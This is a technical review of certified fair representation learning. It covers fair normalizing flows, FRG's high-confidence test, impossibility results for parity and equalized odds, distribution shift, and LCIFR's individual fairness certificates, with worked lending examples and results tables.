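The calculation starts from p₀ and p₁, the densities of the original records. The bureau does not know these densities, so it has to fit a model to each group, and the guarantee is exact only for a population that follows those models. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each model is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the true density, the real distance between the groups' representations is at most ε higher than the computed one. For example, if the computed distance is 0.22 and each model is off by 0.1, the real distance is at most 0.42.

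The bureau usually cannot measure how inaccurate its models are. Comparing a fitted density with an unknown population is as hard as comparing the men with the women, because the argument with a million outputs applies to both. Suppose the women in the income example reported whole thousands while the men reported exact amounts. A smooth density model would miss this difference, and the computed distance would still be 0. But an invertible encoder preserves every detail, so a lender could recognise the women by their evenly spaced values of z.

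The bounds held on real data against the attacks that Balunović and colleagues tried. They compared their method with three adversarial methods on the Adult dataset, using both the type of adversary from training and a stronger attack, either a larger network or a network with preprocessed inputs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy on the task | Adversary of the type used in training | Stronger attack | Bound for the estimated densities |
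|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9 | 50.0 | 85.2 | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.6 | none |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4 | not applicable | 59.6 | 61.1 |

The attack on fair normalizing flows came within 1.5 percentage points of the bound, so the bound is fairly tight if the density models are good. The result doesn't prove that the models are good, because a better attack might exceed the bound. Balunović and colleagues also made density estimation easier by dropping uninformative columns and sorting the Adult dataset's continuous features into categories. They suggest that regulators set up a framework for density estimation, and acknowledge that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data.

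The loss in accuracy varied. On a crime dataset, reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. The method also requires each person's group to choose the encoder. Anyone who has the encoders and learns an applicant's sex can recover the whole record from z.

### FRG: train an adversary and test once

Luo and colleagues presented FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees) at NeurIPS 2025. It needs no density model and works with most kinds of neural encoder. The user chooses a threshold ε and an error probability δ, and FRG returns either an encoder or "No Solution Found".

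FRG splits the training data into one part for building the encoder and another for the final test. In the experiments, these were 90% and 10% of the data. On the first part, FRG trains a variational autoencoder to preserve as much of each record as possible, under the constraint that the encoder is predicted to pass the test. It trains an adversary at the same time, updating it 1 to 10 times after each encoder update.

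The forecast repeatedly uses the same records, so it tends to be too optimistic. FRG therefore multiplies the forecast bound by a factor, normally 2. Luo and colleagues compared different factors on Adult under a strict setting, ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01. With factors up to 1.5, no encoder passed the final test. Every encoder passed with a factor of 2, and a classifier predicted income from the representations with an AUC of 0.59. Every encoder also passed with factors of 2.25 or more, but the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

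FRG then freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary on the same records to predict s. The adversary's guess ŷ should have the largest possible gap between the groups. Luo and colleagues prove that

gap = |Cov(ŷ, s)| / Var(s)

To see why, let π be the share of people with s = 1, and let a and b be the rates at which the adversary guesses 1 in group 1 and in group 0. The covariance is π(1 − π)(a − b) and the variance of s is π(1 − π), so their ratio is a − b, and the gap is its absolute value. With groups of equal size and rates of 60% and 40%, the covariance is 0.05, the variance is 0.25 and the gap is 0.2. The variance does not depend on the adversary, so the adversary with the largest absolute covariance also has the largest gap.

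For the final test, FRG applies the adversary to the held-out records and forms m pairs, each with one person from each group. The difference between the two guesses in a pair is −1, 0 or 1. FRG computes a confidence interval for the average difference with Student's t-test:

average difference ± t · (standard deviation of the differences) / √m

The value of t allows an error probability of δ/2 at each end of the interval. FRG returns the encoder if both ends are within ε of 0. Suppose there are 5,000 pairs, δ is 0.1, and the adversary guesses "man" for 53% of the men and 50% of the women. The interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.046, so the encoder passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.04.

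If the encoder fails the test, FRG reports "No Solution Found" instead of testing another, which avoids the multiple comparisons problem. With δ = 0.1, a bureau that tested up to 20 unfair encoders, each on fresh records, and stopped at the first to pass would release an unfair encoder up to 88% of the time.

The guarantee limits the share of runs that end with an unfair encoder, not the share of released encoders that are unfair. If the search proposed only unfair encoders and a tenth of them passed by luck, every released encoder would be unfair and the guarantee would still hold. A bureau should therefore be more suspicious of an encoder if most runs of the same procedure find no solution.

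### Results on three datasets

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult, on the Health insurance records, and on California census data that they call Income. They compared it with LAFTR, ICVAE, FCRL, FARE, LMIFR and CFAIR. The sensitive attribute was gender for Adult and Health, and marital status in five categories for Income. They set δ to 0.1 and trained each method 20 times on different random training sets. The thresholds ran from 0.04 to 0.16 for Adult and Health and from 0.16 to 0.48 for Income. They also trained a network to predict the sensitive attribute from each representation.

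FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of trials and kept the gap within the threshold in at least 90%. LMIFR, LAFTR, FCRL and CFAIR met the threshold on the validation data but often exceeded it on test data for the same task. Most of the competing methods exceeded it even more often when the network's task was to predict the sensitive attribute. ICVAE reliably stayed within the threshold on Adult and Health, and FARE did so on all three datasets, but FRG's representations tended to allow more accurate predictions, especially at low thresholds.

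Part of FRG's advantage comes from its safety margin. Luo and colleagues chose the most accurate settings for the other methods whose validation gap met the threshold, so a gap of 0.039 passed when the threshold was 0.04. Small differences between samples can then push the gap over the threshold. A bureau could add FRG's final test to LAFTR or FCRL and reject many of those encoders.

Twenty trials are also too few to confirm that a method fails at most 10% of the time. Even if it never fails in 20 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is almost 14%.

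FARE's certificates were loose, and several thresholds produced the same certificate. Luo and colleagues suggest that FARE's small number of outputs is the cause. But FARE's bound applies to every classifier, while FRG's number bounds the gap of one trained adversary and covers other classifiers only if none of them has a larger gap.

### A weak adversary can pass an unfair encoder

The proof of FRG's guarantee assumes the adversary in the final test is optimal. In practice, Luo and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way and describe it as an approximation.

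Suppose z is a whole number from 1 to 20. Each odd number is the value of z for 9% of the men and 1% of the women, and each even number for 1% of the men and 9% of the women. A lender who approves only the odd numbers accepts 90% of the men and 10% of the women, a gap of 0.8. If the adversary can use only a single cut-off and guesses "man" for every number up to 3, it guesses "man" for 19% of the men and 11% of the women. That is a gap of 0.08, and no other cut-off gives a larger one.

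With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 5,000 pairs, the upper end of the interval is typically about 0.092. The encoder therefore passes in almost nine runs out of ten, although under the guarantee an unfair encoder should pass in at most one run in ten. More test data makes this worse, because it only makes the estimate of this adversary's gap more precise. With 50,000 pairs, the encoder passes practically every time.

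A neural network would solve this example easily, but networks have failed in the same way on real representations. In the comparison by Balunović and colleagues, the training adversary for MaxEnt-ARL had an accuracy of 50.0%, while a stronger attack reached 85.2%. If these are balanced accuracies, the gaps are 0 and 0.70. The attackers in the FRG experiments were also networks, so those experiments cannot show whether a different kind of model would do better. The automated search by Cerrato and colleagues did better on other representations.

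Even a well-trained adversary can miss a gap if its objective is ordinary accuracy, because it may predict the larger group for everyone. In Adult, one gender makes up two thirds of the records. The problem is greater for Income, where the widowed and the separated each make up 2% of the records, so an accurate adversary would rarely predict either status. The bureau can correct this by weighting all groups equally in training.

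The size of the test set suggests that something like this may have happened on Adult. The final test used about 2,460 records, about 820 of them from the smaller group. If each person appears in only one pair, an adversary that guesses each gender half the time has a margin of 0.041, so no encoder could pass at ε = 0.04 even with a measured gap of 0. Yet FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of trials. Either the adversary gave nearly everyone the same answer, the test used people in several pairs, or it used the adversary's probabilities instead of its guesses. Giving nearly everyone the same answer is appropriate if z reveals nothing about gender, but a poor adversary can also do this when z reveals a lot.

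### Doing without the optimal adversary

An earlier version of FRG, in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), did not need this assumption. It tested an upper bound on the mutual information between z and s, which limits the gap of every classifier. The 2025 paper moves this version to an appendix because the bound is too loose. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.2 on Adult requires mutual information of at most 0.0064 bits, but the bound that Luo and colleagues could compute also includes everything else z reveals about a person. The representation can therefore carry an average of only 0.0064 bits about the whole record, whereas the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 1 bit. The resulting encoders kept the gap near 0 but predicted income poorly.

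As shown earlier, the total variation distance exactly equals the largest demographic parity gap of any classifier, though it is hard to estimate. Luo and colleagues also rule out this distance, but their reason, that no known function relates it to the gap, is mistaken. The bureau could try the calculation with bell curves on FRG's own encoder, which already adds noise to z. That would cover every classifier without training an adversary, but the result might be too large to be useful, since the representations for Adult had 50 dimensions and the curves may hardly overlap.

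FRG's t-test also assumes that the average difference is normally distributed, which is reasonable with several hundred pairs. Luo and colleagues tried Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need this assumption, but found it too conservative. With 820 pairs and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 0.086, about twice the t-test's margin for an adversary that guesses each gender half the time.

As with FARE, the records must also be independent. If every person appears twice in the test data, 820 pairs contain only as much information as 410, and the correct margin is 0.058 instead of 0.041.

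### Work from 2026

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that passing a fixed list of tests cannot certify fairness. Each test compares the average of some function in the two groups, as FRG does with its adversary's guesses. With a suitable kernel, the difference between the groups can be represented as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each test measures the vector's component in one direction. If every test on the list gives 0 but the groups differ, the vector is perpendicular to all the tested directions, so a test in the vector's own direction would give a nonzero result. The theorem concerns people's original features, but the same proof works for z.

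The remaining difference may be small, so the theorem does not show that an encoder passing FRG's test is seriously unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as the number of well-chosen tests grows. This result assumes that the groups differ little in directions where the data hardly vary, and a bureau would have to justify that assumption for its own records.

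Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually, so that a producer can see how much useful information each step removes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes an autoencoder with theoretical guarantees that hold under conditions on the whole population. To turn these guarantees into a certificate, a bureau would have to show from its sample that the trained network meets those conditions.

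*FairSplit* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the number of dimensions and on a kernel measure of dependence between z and s. For a linear classifier, it limits the difference between the groups' average scores. As with LEACE, a lender who applies a threshold to the scores can therefore still produce a larger gap.

Even linear guarantees are uncertain on new data when groups are small. He et al. adapted LEACE to remove an attribute separately within each group of people who share a true label. For the chest X-rays, they had only about 100 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the guarantee is only approximate for new patients.

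## What no fair representation can guarantee

Suppose the bureau knew the exact total variation distance between its two groups, without sampling error or reliance on a trained adversary. It still could not guarantee accurate decisions, fairness for another lender's applicants, equal error rates, or safety when a lender combines z with other data.

How much each of these limits matters depends on what the lender wants. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of data consumer. A hostile consumer sets out to discriminate, so a representation protects against it only if every classifier on z is fair. An accuracy-driven consumer ignores fairness and picks the classifier with the fewest errors, so only the most accurate classifiers on z have to be fair. A fairness-driven consumer wants a classifier that is fair and reasonably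 accurate, so z must allow at least one such classifier.

### The cost in accuracy

If two groups repay at different rates, a lender who approves them at nearly equal rates must make mistakes. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon, gives the minimum. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, Err₀ and Err₁ the shares of each group for whom the classifier is wrong, and Δ its demographic parity gap. Then

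Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ | p₀ − p₁ | − Δ

This follows from the triangle inequality. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only because of mistakes, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. Group 0's approval rate is therefore within Err₀ of p₀, and group 1's is within Err₁ of p₁. The two approval rates differ by at most Δ, so |p₀ − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + Δ + Err₁.

If the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and the gap between the groups' approval rates is at most 0.05, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.15, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.075 or more. A lender can reach the minimum sum by refusing a quarter of the repayers in the first group and making no other mistakes. It then approves 45% of the first group and 40% of the second.

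A certificate T limits the gap of every lender who uses only z, so each lender's error rates on the two groups must sum to at least | p₀ − p₁ | − T. If the bureau lowers T, it raises this minimum for every task with unequal base rates. Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group because it weights each group by its size. If the group with an error rate of 15% makes up 10% of the applicants and the other group has no errors, the overall error rate is only 1.5%.

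Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult data, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn at least $50,000. They gave more and more weight to an adversary trained to predict sex. The last column of the table gives the minimum set by the inequality above.

| Weight on the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Minimum sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
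| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

All four networks made far more errors than the theorem requires. Lowering the gap from 0.189 to 0.032 added only 0.020 to the sum of the errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered the gap by only 0.004 and added another 0.065 to the sum, an increase that came from the training method. A lender whose predictions are already imperfect may therefore be able to reduce its gap without adding many errors, but one with nearly perfect predictions cannot.

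The inequality applies to any classifier with a small gap, whether or not it uses a fair representation. Using a fair representation can reduce accuracy further, but *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* shows that it does not have to. Agarwal and Deshpande assume that the bureau knows the population exactly, can use each applicant's group, and may assign representations partly at random. They rank the members of each group by their probability of repaying and cut both rankings at the same percentiles. The top slice of each group gets the first value of z, the next slice gets the second, and so on. Each value then contains the same share of both groups, so the distance between the groups is 0.

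Their example has two groups of equal size. Everyone in group A has the same record, and 75% of them repay. Half of group D also has this record, but only 50% of that half repay. The other half has a different record, and none of them repay. Without randomness, a lender can satisfy demographic parity only by approving everyone or no one, and is wrong about half the applicants either way. The bureau gives z₁ to a random half of group A and to the half of group D that shares group A's record, and z₂ to everyone else. A lender who approves only z₁ satisfies parity and is wrong about 37.5% of the applicants. No classifier that satisfies parity does better, even with the full records. With no fairness requirement, the lowest possible error is 25%.

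This representation has other drawbacks. Members of group A with identical records get different decisions by chance, and the bureau needs to know the repayment probabilities for one particular task. McNamara and colleagues give a related condition for deterministic encoders: the cost of mistrust is 0 exactly when the encoder merges only people for whom the same decision best balances accuracy and fairness.

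Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) present a broader negative result in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They argue that if the training and test populations are the same, a fair representation cannot both remove information about s that an ordinary model would have kept and retain everything useful for predicting y. In their view, a well-trained ordinary model keeps information about s only when it helps to predict y, so removing that information must make the prediction worse.

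Their proof assumes that a representation independent of s must ignore every feature caused by s, but this is not always true. In the example by Balunović and colleagues described earlier, flipping the signs of one group's numbers hides the group and loses nothing needed to predict the label. The encoder must use the features that reveal the group to know which signs to flip. A weaker claim holds in general. On an unchanged population, no classifier on z can do better than the best classifier on the original records x, because encoding x and then classifying z is itself a way to classify x.

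Jones and colleagues also did 660 training runs on five sets of medical images, covering 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When the training and test images came from the same population, adversarial training left accuracy about the same or lowered it, in both groups and in every combination. A lender who cares mainly about accuracy and loses some of it this way has a reason to look for data outside z, which the bureau's certificate does not cover.

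### Applicants who differ from the bureau's population

In the three-value example used earlier, the distance between the groups was 0.2. Suppose a new lender attracts different applicants:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, bureau's population | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group B, bureau's population | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Group A, new lender's applicants | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group B, new lender's applicants | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

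The distance is now 0.7. A lender who accepts only z₁ approves 80% of group A and 10% of group B, although the encoder and the classifier have not changed.

Lechner and colleagues prove that every classifier that does not treat everyone alike is badly unfair on some population. Any such classifier approves someone in one group and refuses someone in the other. If everyone in group A gets the same decision, someone in group B must get the opposite one, because the classifier does not treat everyone alike. If group A contains both decisions, then for anyone in group B, someone in group A gets the opposite decision. In a population where half the people are like the approved person and half are like the refused one, the classifier approves all of one group and none of the other, a gap of 1 in approval rates. A representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity on every population only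 if it gives everyone the same z.

A similar result holds for equalized odds, using the average of the between-group differences in false positive and false negative rates. Unless a classifier is always right, always wrong or constant, this average is at least 0.5 on some population. A classifier that is always right is exempt because it makes no errors in either group, whatever the population.

These populations are extreme, and not every change in the population is harmful. The parity gap does not depend on group sizes, so the certificate fails only when the mix of records inside a group changes. Lechner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the training data contained 10,000 and 20,000, but this difference in group sizes would not by itself break the certificate.

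Such changes are common, since the people who apply for loans differ between institutions, branches, dates and the sums requested. The bureau's certificate can fail on the day it is issued, because a lender's applicants are rarely a random sample of the bureau's population. Populations also change over time. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses data from US states to show how changes between 2014 and 2018 could make a classifier trained on the 2014 data both less fair and less accurate. A hostile lender can also create the shift itself. In the example, it could advertise to members of group A who are likely to have z₁ and members of group B who are likely to have z₃.

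The usual reply is that the positive results assume a fixed population from which the bureau has data. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is possible under that assumption. When the population changes, the bureau can recertify the same encoder, as with FARE's trees, if it has a sample of the lender's applicants that includes their groups. In the example, the new certificate would be correct but at least 0.7, so a lender who needs a guarantee of 0.2 would also need a new encoder. If the bureau can justify a limit on how much the population may change, it can instead allow for the worst change within that limit.

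A fairness-driven lender has another option. With the new applicants, it can accept both z₁ and z₃, which approves 90% of each group.

Even when the population is fixed, the bureau has only a sample of it. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, with finite data, no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance across groups, even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. This worst-case result about learning does not invalidate certificates, because a bureau can withhold an encoder that fails its test, as FRG does.

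A fair representation can also benefit from a difference between populations. Jones and colleagues biased one group's training images by removing some of them, corrupting them, or mislabelling some, and then tested on unaltered images. Adversarial training raised accuracy for the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the sensitive attribute was also clear from them. It gave little benefit with the other two kinds of bias, and it lowered accuracy for both groups when little about the attribute could be inferred from the images. Testing for such a benefit outside the laboratory is difficult because it requires an unbiased dataset, and a developer who had one could train on it instead.

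### Equalized odds for more than one task

A guarantee of demographic parity covers even tasks the bureau did not anticipate, as long as the population stays the same, because the parity gap does not depend on true labels. Equalized odds does depend on them, so its guarantee does not extend to new tasks in the same way. As in the earlier example, two groups can have identical distributions of z while a lender approves every repayer in one group and none in the other.

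With labels for one task, the bureau can rule this out by matching the groups separately among repayers and non-repayers, as described earlier. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove that if the match is exact, the parity gap of every classifier on z is at most the difference in base rates. Under equalized odds, a classifier approves the same share u of the repayers in both groups and the same share v of the non-repayers. Group 0's approval rate is p₀u + (1 − p₀)v, and group 1's is p₁u + (1 − p₁)v, so

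Δ = | p₀ − p₁ | · | u − v | ≤ | p₀ − p₁ |

In the earlier mortgage example, that difference is about 0.23. The accuracy limit also disappears, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds.

A representation that allows perfect predictions for two tasks can also allow a model to violate equalized odds on one of them. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each. In group A, 60 people would repay a mortgage, and in group B 40 would. In both groups, 50 people would repay a car loan. A representation that allows perfect predictions for both loans must reveal who would repay each one. A car-finance company can then use it to approve exactly the people who would repay a mortgage, which is 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Because half of each group would repay a car loan, this gap of 20 percentage points is the average of the gap among people who would repay a car loan and the gap among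 people who would not. At least one of those gaps must be 20 points or more, so the company violates equalized odds.

Lechner and colleagues prove that if two tasks concern the same population and at least one has unequal base rates, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

The proof sorts people into four types: those who would repay both loans, only the mortgage, only the car loan, or neither. Suppose every classifier satisfies equalized odds for both tasks, and consider one that approves everyone who would repay the mortgage. Among people who would repay the car loan, it must approve the same share of each group, so the ratio of "both" to "only the car loan" is the same in the two groups. Among people who would not repay the car loan, the ratio of "only the mortgage" to "neither" must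 also be the same. A classifier that approves everyone who would repay the car loan gives two more equal ratios, "both" to "only the mortgage" and "only the car loan" to "neither". Together these ratios determine the share of every type, so the two groups have the same shares and therefore the same base rates for both loans.

The theorem does not hold when one task's labels are the exact opposite of the other's, such as repaying and defaulting on the same loan, but its statement omits this exception. In this case, two of the four types are empty and no ratio connects the other two. In the loan example, a representation that consists only of the repayment label meets all the conditions, even with unequal base rates.

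An equalized-odds certificate must specify its task, because changing the labels changes which people the bureau compares. Several certificates can hold for one representation, but the theorem shows that if the base rates differ, the representation must then lose some accuracy on at least one task.

This limit mainly concerns the hostile lender. If z allows perfect predictions for both loans, a mortgage bank and a car-finance company that both aim for accuracy will make no errors, so each will satisfy equalized odds on its own task. In practice, neither lender can predict perfectly, and their errors may be unevenly divided between the groups.

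A representation cannot guarantee some fairness measures even for a single known task. Predictive rate parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in both groups, and likewise for refused applicants. If a hostile lender ignores the representation z and approves everyone, the share of approved applicants who repay is each group's base rate. Lechner and colleagues conclude that no representation can guarantee predictive rate parity for every classifier unless the base rates are equal.

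### Features that are harmless alone

Two features that each reveal nothing about s can together reveal it completely, as the two-bit codes described earlier did. A bureau could create such a pair by flipping a coin for each applicant, recording the result as u, and computing v = u ⊕ s (exclusive or), so that v differs from u exactly when the applicant is in group 1.

Each feature alone would receive a perfect certificate, yet the two together allow a parity gap of 1. Real data will rarely contain such an exact pair, but a milder version arises whenever the relationship between two features differs between the groups. Lechner and colleagues construct a similar example with eight people, in which each of two features alone guarantees equalized odds for every classifier, but the two together allow the largest possible violation.

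Certificates from different data producers therefore cannot simply be combined. A lender that buys one representation from a credit bureau and another from a telephone company may be able to discriminate by using both together, even though each certificate is correct. The sum of the two certified values is a valid bound if the representations are independent within each group. In the coin example they are not, because u determines v within each group. The same problem arises when one bureau updates its encoder. A lender that kept last year's representations can compare them with this year's, so the bureau has to certify the old and new versions together.

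An extra feature can never reduce the worst gap a hostile lender could produce, because the lender can ignore it. If the lender instead aims for accuracy, the feature can widen or narrow the gap. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women who would not repay, and a lender wrongly approves ten of each. A new feature identifies those ten women, so the lender now refuses them. The lender's decisions are more accurate, but its false positive rates are now 10% for men and 0% for women. If the lender could already identify the ten men, the same feature would have made both rates 0%.

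A fairness-driven lender can only gain from extra features. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which neither of two features helps predict the label on its own, but together they allow a classifier that is fair and perfectly accurate. Restricting such a lender to z may therefore remove information it needs to be fair. Their results also count against rules that judge one feature at a time. They mention "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from using criminal history in hiring. Whether removing a feature makes decisions fairer depends on what other information the employer has and what it is trying to achieve.

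### Approximate guarantees for several measures

Useful approximate guarantees may be possible even where exact ones are not. In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) ask what a data owner can guarantee without knowing the task, assuming the population does not change. They consider seven measures: the demographic parity gap, the differences in true positive and false positive rates, the average of those two differences, and three measures of calibration. Calibration concerns whether a given score corresponds to the same chance of repaying in each group.

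The bounds on the seven measures depend on the total variation distance between the groups in z, which should be small, and on how well z predicts the true label for the task. If the distance is 0 and z predicts the label perfectly, all seven measures are 0 for every classifier, but this is possible only when the base rates are equal. Otherwise, each measure is at most a constant times the larger of the distance and the shortfall from perfect prediction, where the constant depends on the base rates and the group sizes.

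A simple argument shows why accurate prediction helps. Let c be the best predictor of y from z, with error rates Err₀ and Err₁, and let T be the certified distance between the groups. Take any classifier g. The share of a group that g approves and c predicts will repay depends only on z, so it differs between the groups by at most T. Replacing the prediction c with the true label changes this share by at most the group's error rate. The share of a group that g approves and that really repays therefore differs between the groups by at most T + Err₀ + Err₁. Dividing by the base rates to get true positive rates adds a term for the difference between them:

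difference in true positive rates ≤ (T + Err₀ + Err₁ + | p₀ − p₁ |) / max(p₀, p₁)

Suppose T is 0.02. If both groups have base rates of 50% and error rates of 2%, the difference is at most 0.12. If the base rates are instead 52% and 48%, it is at most about 0.19. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the accuracy limit means the two error rates must sum to at least 0.18, so the bound on the difference is at least 0.67. Such a guarantee is therefore useful only when the base rates are close and z predicts the label well.

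Shen and colleagues calculate the best possible bounds with linear programs, which are optimisation problems that standard software solves quickly. They prove that it is enough to consider three-bit representations for differences in error rates and four-bit representations for calibration. No method can push their calibration measures below half the difference in base rates, because that much of the disparity is in the labels. In their experiments on tabular and image data, decisions on tasks not used in training became fairer on all seven measures, and every computed bound held.

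The bureau can certify T without knowing the task, but only a lender with labels can measure how well z predicts them. A regulator who wants a guarantee of equal error rates therefore needs figures from both. Shen and colleagues offer no useful guarantee for tasks that z predicts poorly, but they argue that people are unlikely to use such inaccurate predictions. This is reasonable for a lender that wants accuracy, but a hostile lender may not care about it.

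Many real outcomes are also hard to predict even with good data. For the network that Zhao and Gordon trained on the Adult dataset with an adversary weight of 5, the error rates summed to 0.295 and the parity gap was 0.032. If T were as low as that gap and no classifier made fewer errors, the simple bound on the difference in true positive rates would be about 1.69, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 1.

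## Individual fairness certificates that join the encoder and the classifier

Most of the bounds so far compare averages over groups. A refused applicant may instead want to know whether the lender would have approved the same application from someone of another race. The bureau can't determine this alone, because the answer depends on the lender's classifier. LCIFR, a method by Ruoss and colleagues, therefore splits the proof in two. The bureau proves that everyone similar to the applicant has a representation within a certain region, and the lender proves that its classifier makes the same decision throughout that region.

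### The bureau's half: a rule and a radius

The regulator first writes a rule for who counts as similar. The earlier rule, for example, requires two people to have the same categorical attributes except race and numerical attributes within α of each other. Rules can combine such conditions with "and", "or" and "not". One rule for the Adult income data allows two people below 37 to differ in age by up to 2.63 years and two people above 37 by up to 5.26 years. A rule for law students ranks them by grades within their own racial group and treats two students from different groups as similar if their ranks differ by less than 24. This rule can therefore require the same decision for students with quite different grades.

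The bureau then trains an encoder f that gives similar people nearly the same representation. It measures the distance between two representations by the coordinate in which they differ most, and aims to keep this distance below a target δ. Each training step has two parts. A search looks for a person x* who is similar to the applicant x but whose representation is far away, and the bureau then changes the encoder's weights to reduce

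max( ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ − δ, 0 )

The loss also includes the error of a classifier that predicts y from z, so that the representation stays useful. Only during training, the search for x* allows fractional categories, such as 0.2 of one race and 0.8 of another, because gradient methods can't jump between categories.

Training doesn't guarantee that every distance ends up below δ, so the bureau computes the actual distance for each applicant:

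ε = largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all x′ similar to x

There may be infinitely many similar people, since income can take any value within α. The bureau therefore writes the question as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each possible race has a variable that is 0 or 1, and exactly one of these must be 1. Another variable represents income and must stay within α of the applicant's income. Each ReLU neuron has one more variable, which records whether its input is positive. Standard software then finds the largest possible change in each coordinate of z, and ε is the largest of these changes. The result covers every similar person, including people who appear in no dataset.

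### The lender's half and the proof

The lender receives z and ε. It doesn't need the applicant's original record or even the rule. It has to show that its classifier g makes the same decision at every point z′ whose coordinates are all within ε of those of z. If g is a neural network, the lender can use another mixed-integer program, which looks for the point in this box where some other decision comes closest to winning. For a linear classifier, which approves when w·z + b is positive, the score can change by at most ε · Σ|w_j| inside the box. The lender therefore only has to check that

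| w·z + b | > ε · Σ |w_j|

The two halves together certify the complete model M(x) = g(f(x)) for this applicant. For any person x′ similar to x, f(x′) lies in the box around z by the definition of ε. The lender has shown that g makes the same decision everywhere in the box, so g(f(x′)) = g(z) and therefore M(x′) = M(x). The proof doesn't depend on how either party trained its model or on any assumption about the population.

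Suppose the representation is a single number and an applicant has z = 0.40 with ε = 0.05. Everyone similar to the applicant then has a z between 0.35 and 0.45. A lender that approves people above 0.50 refuses everyone in this range, so the applicant gets a certificate. The certificate guarantees that no similar person would have been approved, but not that the refusal was sensible. A lender that approves people above 0.43 also refuses the applicant, but it would approve a similar person at 0.44, if there is one, so the check fails.

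The bureau's part of the certificate is the same for both lenders, so it guarantees nothing about decisions until someone has also checked the classifier. A smaller radius doesn't change this. If the bureau divides all its representations by 100, ε falls to 0.0005, but a lender can set its threshold at 0.0043 and the check fails as before. Only a radius of exactly 0, where similar people have identical representations, forces every classifier to treat them alike. By contrast, a bound on the total variation distance limits every lender's parity gap before any of them trains a model.

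The arrangement is still modular because, when a lender retrains, the bureau's radii stay valid and only the lender repeats its check. But the bureau has to compute a new radius for every new applicant, and the lender must not use the radius ε as an input to its decisions. Two similar people can have different radii, so a lender that used them could treat those people differently despite the proof.

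### How many applicants get a certificate

Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR on six datasets with logistic regression as the lender's classifier. The table shows the results for a rule that lets certain categorical attributes, such as gender in Adult and race in Compas, vary freely and lets each numerical attribute vary by 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years of age in Adult. Standard training is the same procedure without the fairness term. All figures are percentages.

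| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, LCIFR | Balanced accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, standard | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 47.5 | 97.6 |
| Compas | 65.6 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 75.6 |
| Crime | 84.4 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 6.2 | 63.3 |
| German credit | 76.0 | 70.0 | 49.8 | 68.0 | 95.5 |
| Health | 80.7 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 24.7 | 97.3 |
| Law School | 84.4 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 11.6 | 28.9 |

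The certified share rose most on Health, by 72.6 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. It was lowest on Law School, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute to the small weight they gave the fairness term there.

The German credit result is much less impressive than it looks because the classifier does no better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for people with positive and negative true labels, is 49.8%. Since 71% of the test applicants were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate. It would also have earned a certificate for every applicant, because a constant decision is individually fair under any rule.

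The same problem affects tasks the bureau didn't plan for. Ruoss and colleagues trained an encoder on the Health dataset without the labels for five groups of medical conditions, then trained a classifier to predict each group from the representation. Across the five tasks, the certified share fell as balanced accuracy rose, from 98.4% certified at 56.0% accuracy to 86.1% certified at 70.8% accuracy. A regulator who sees only the certified share therefore can't tell a fair classifier from one that has learned very little.

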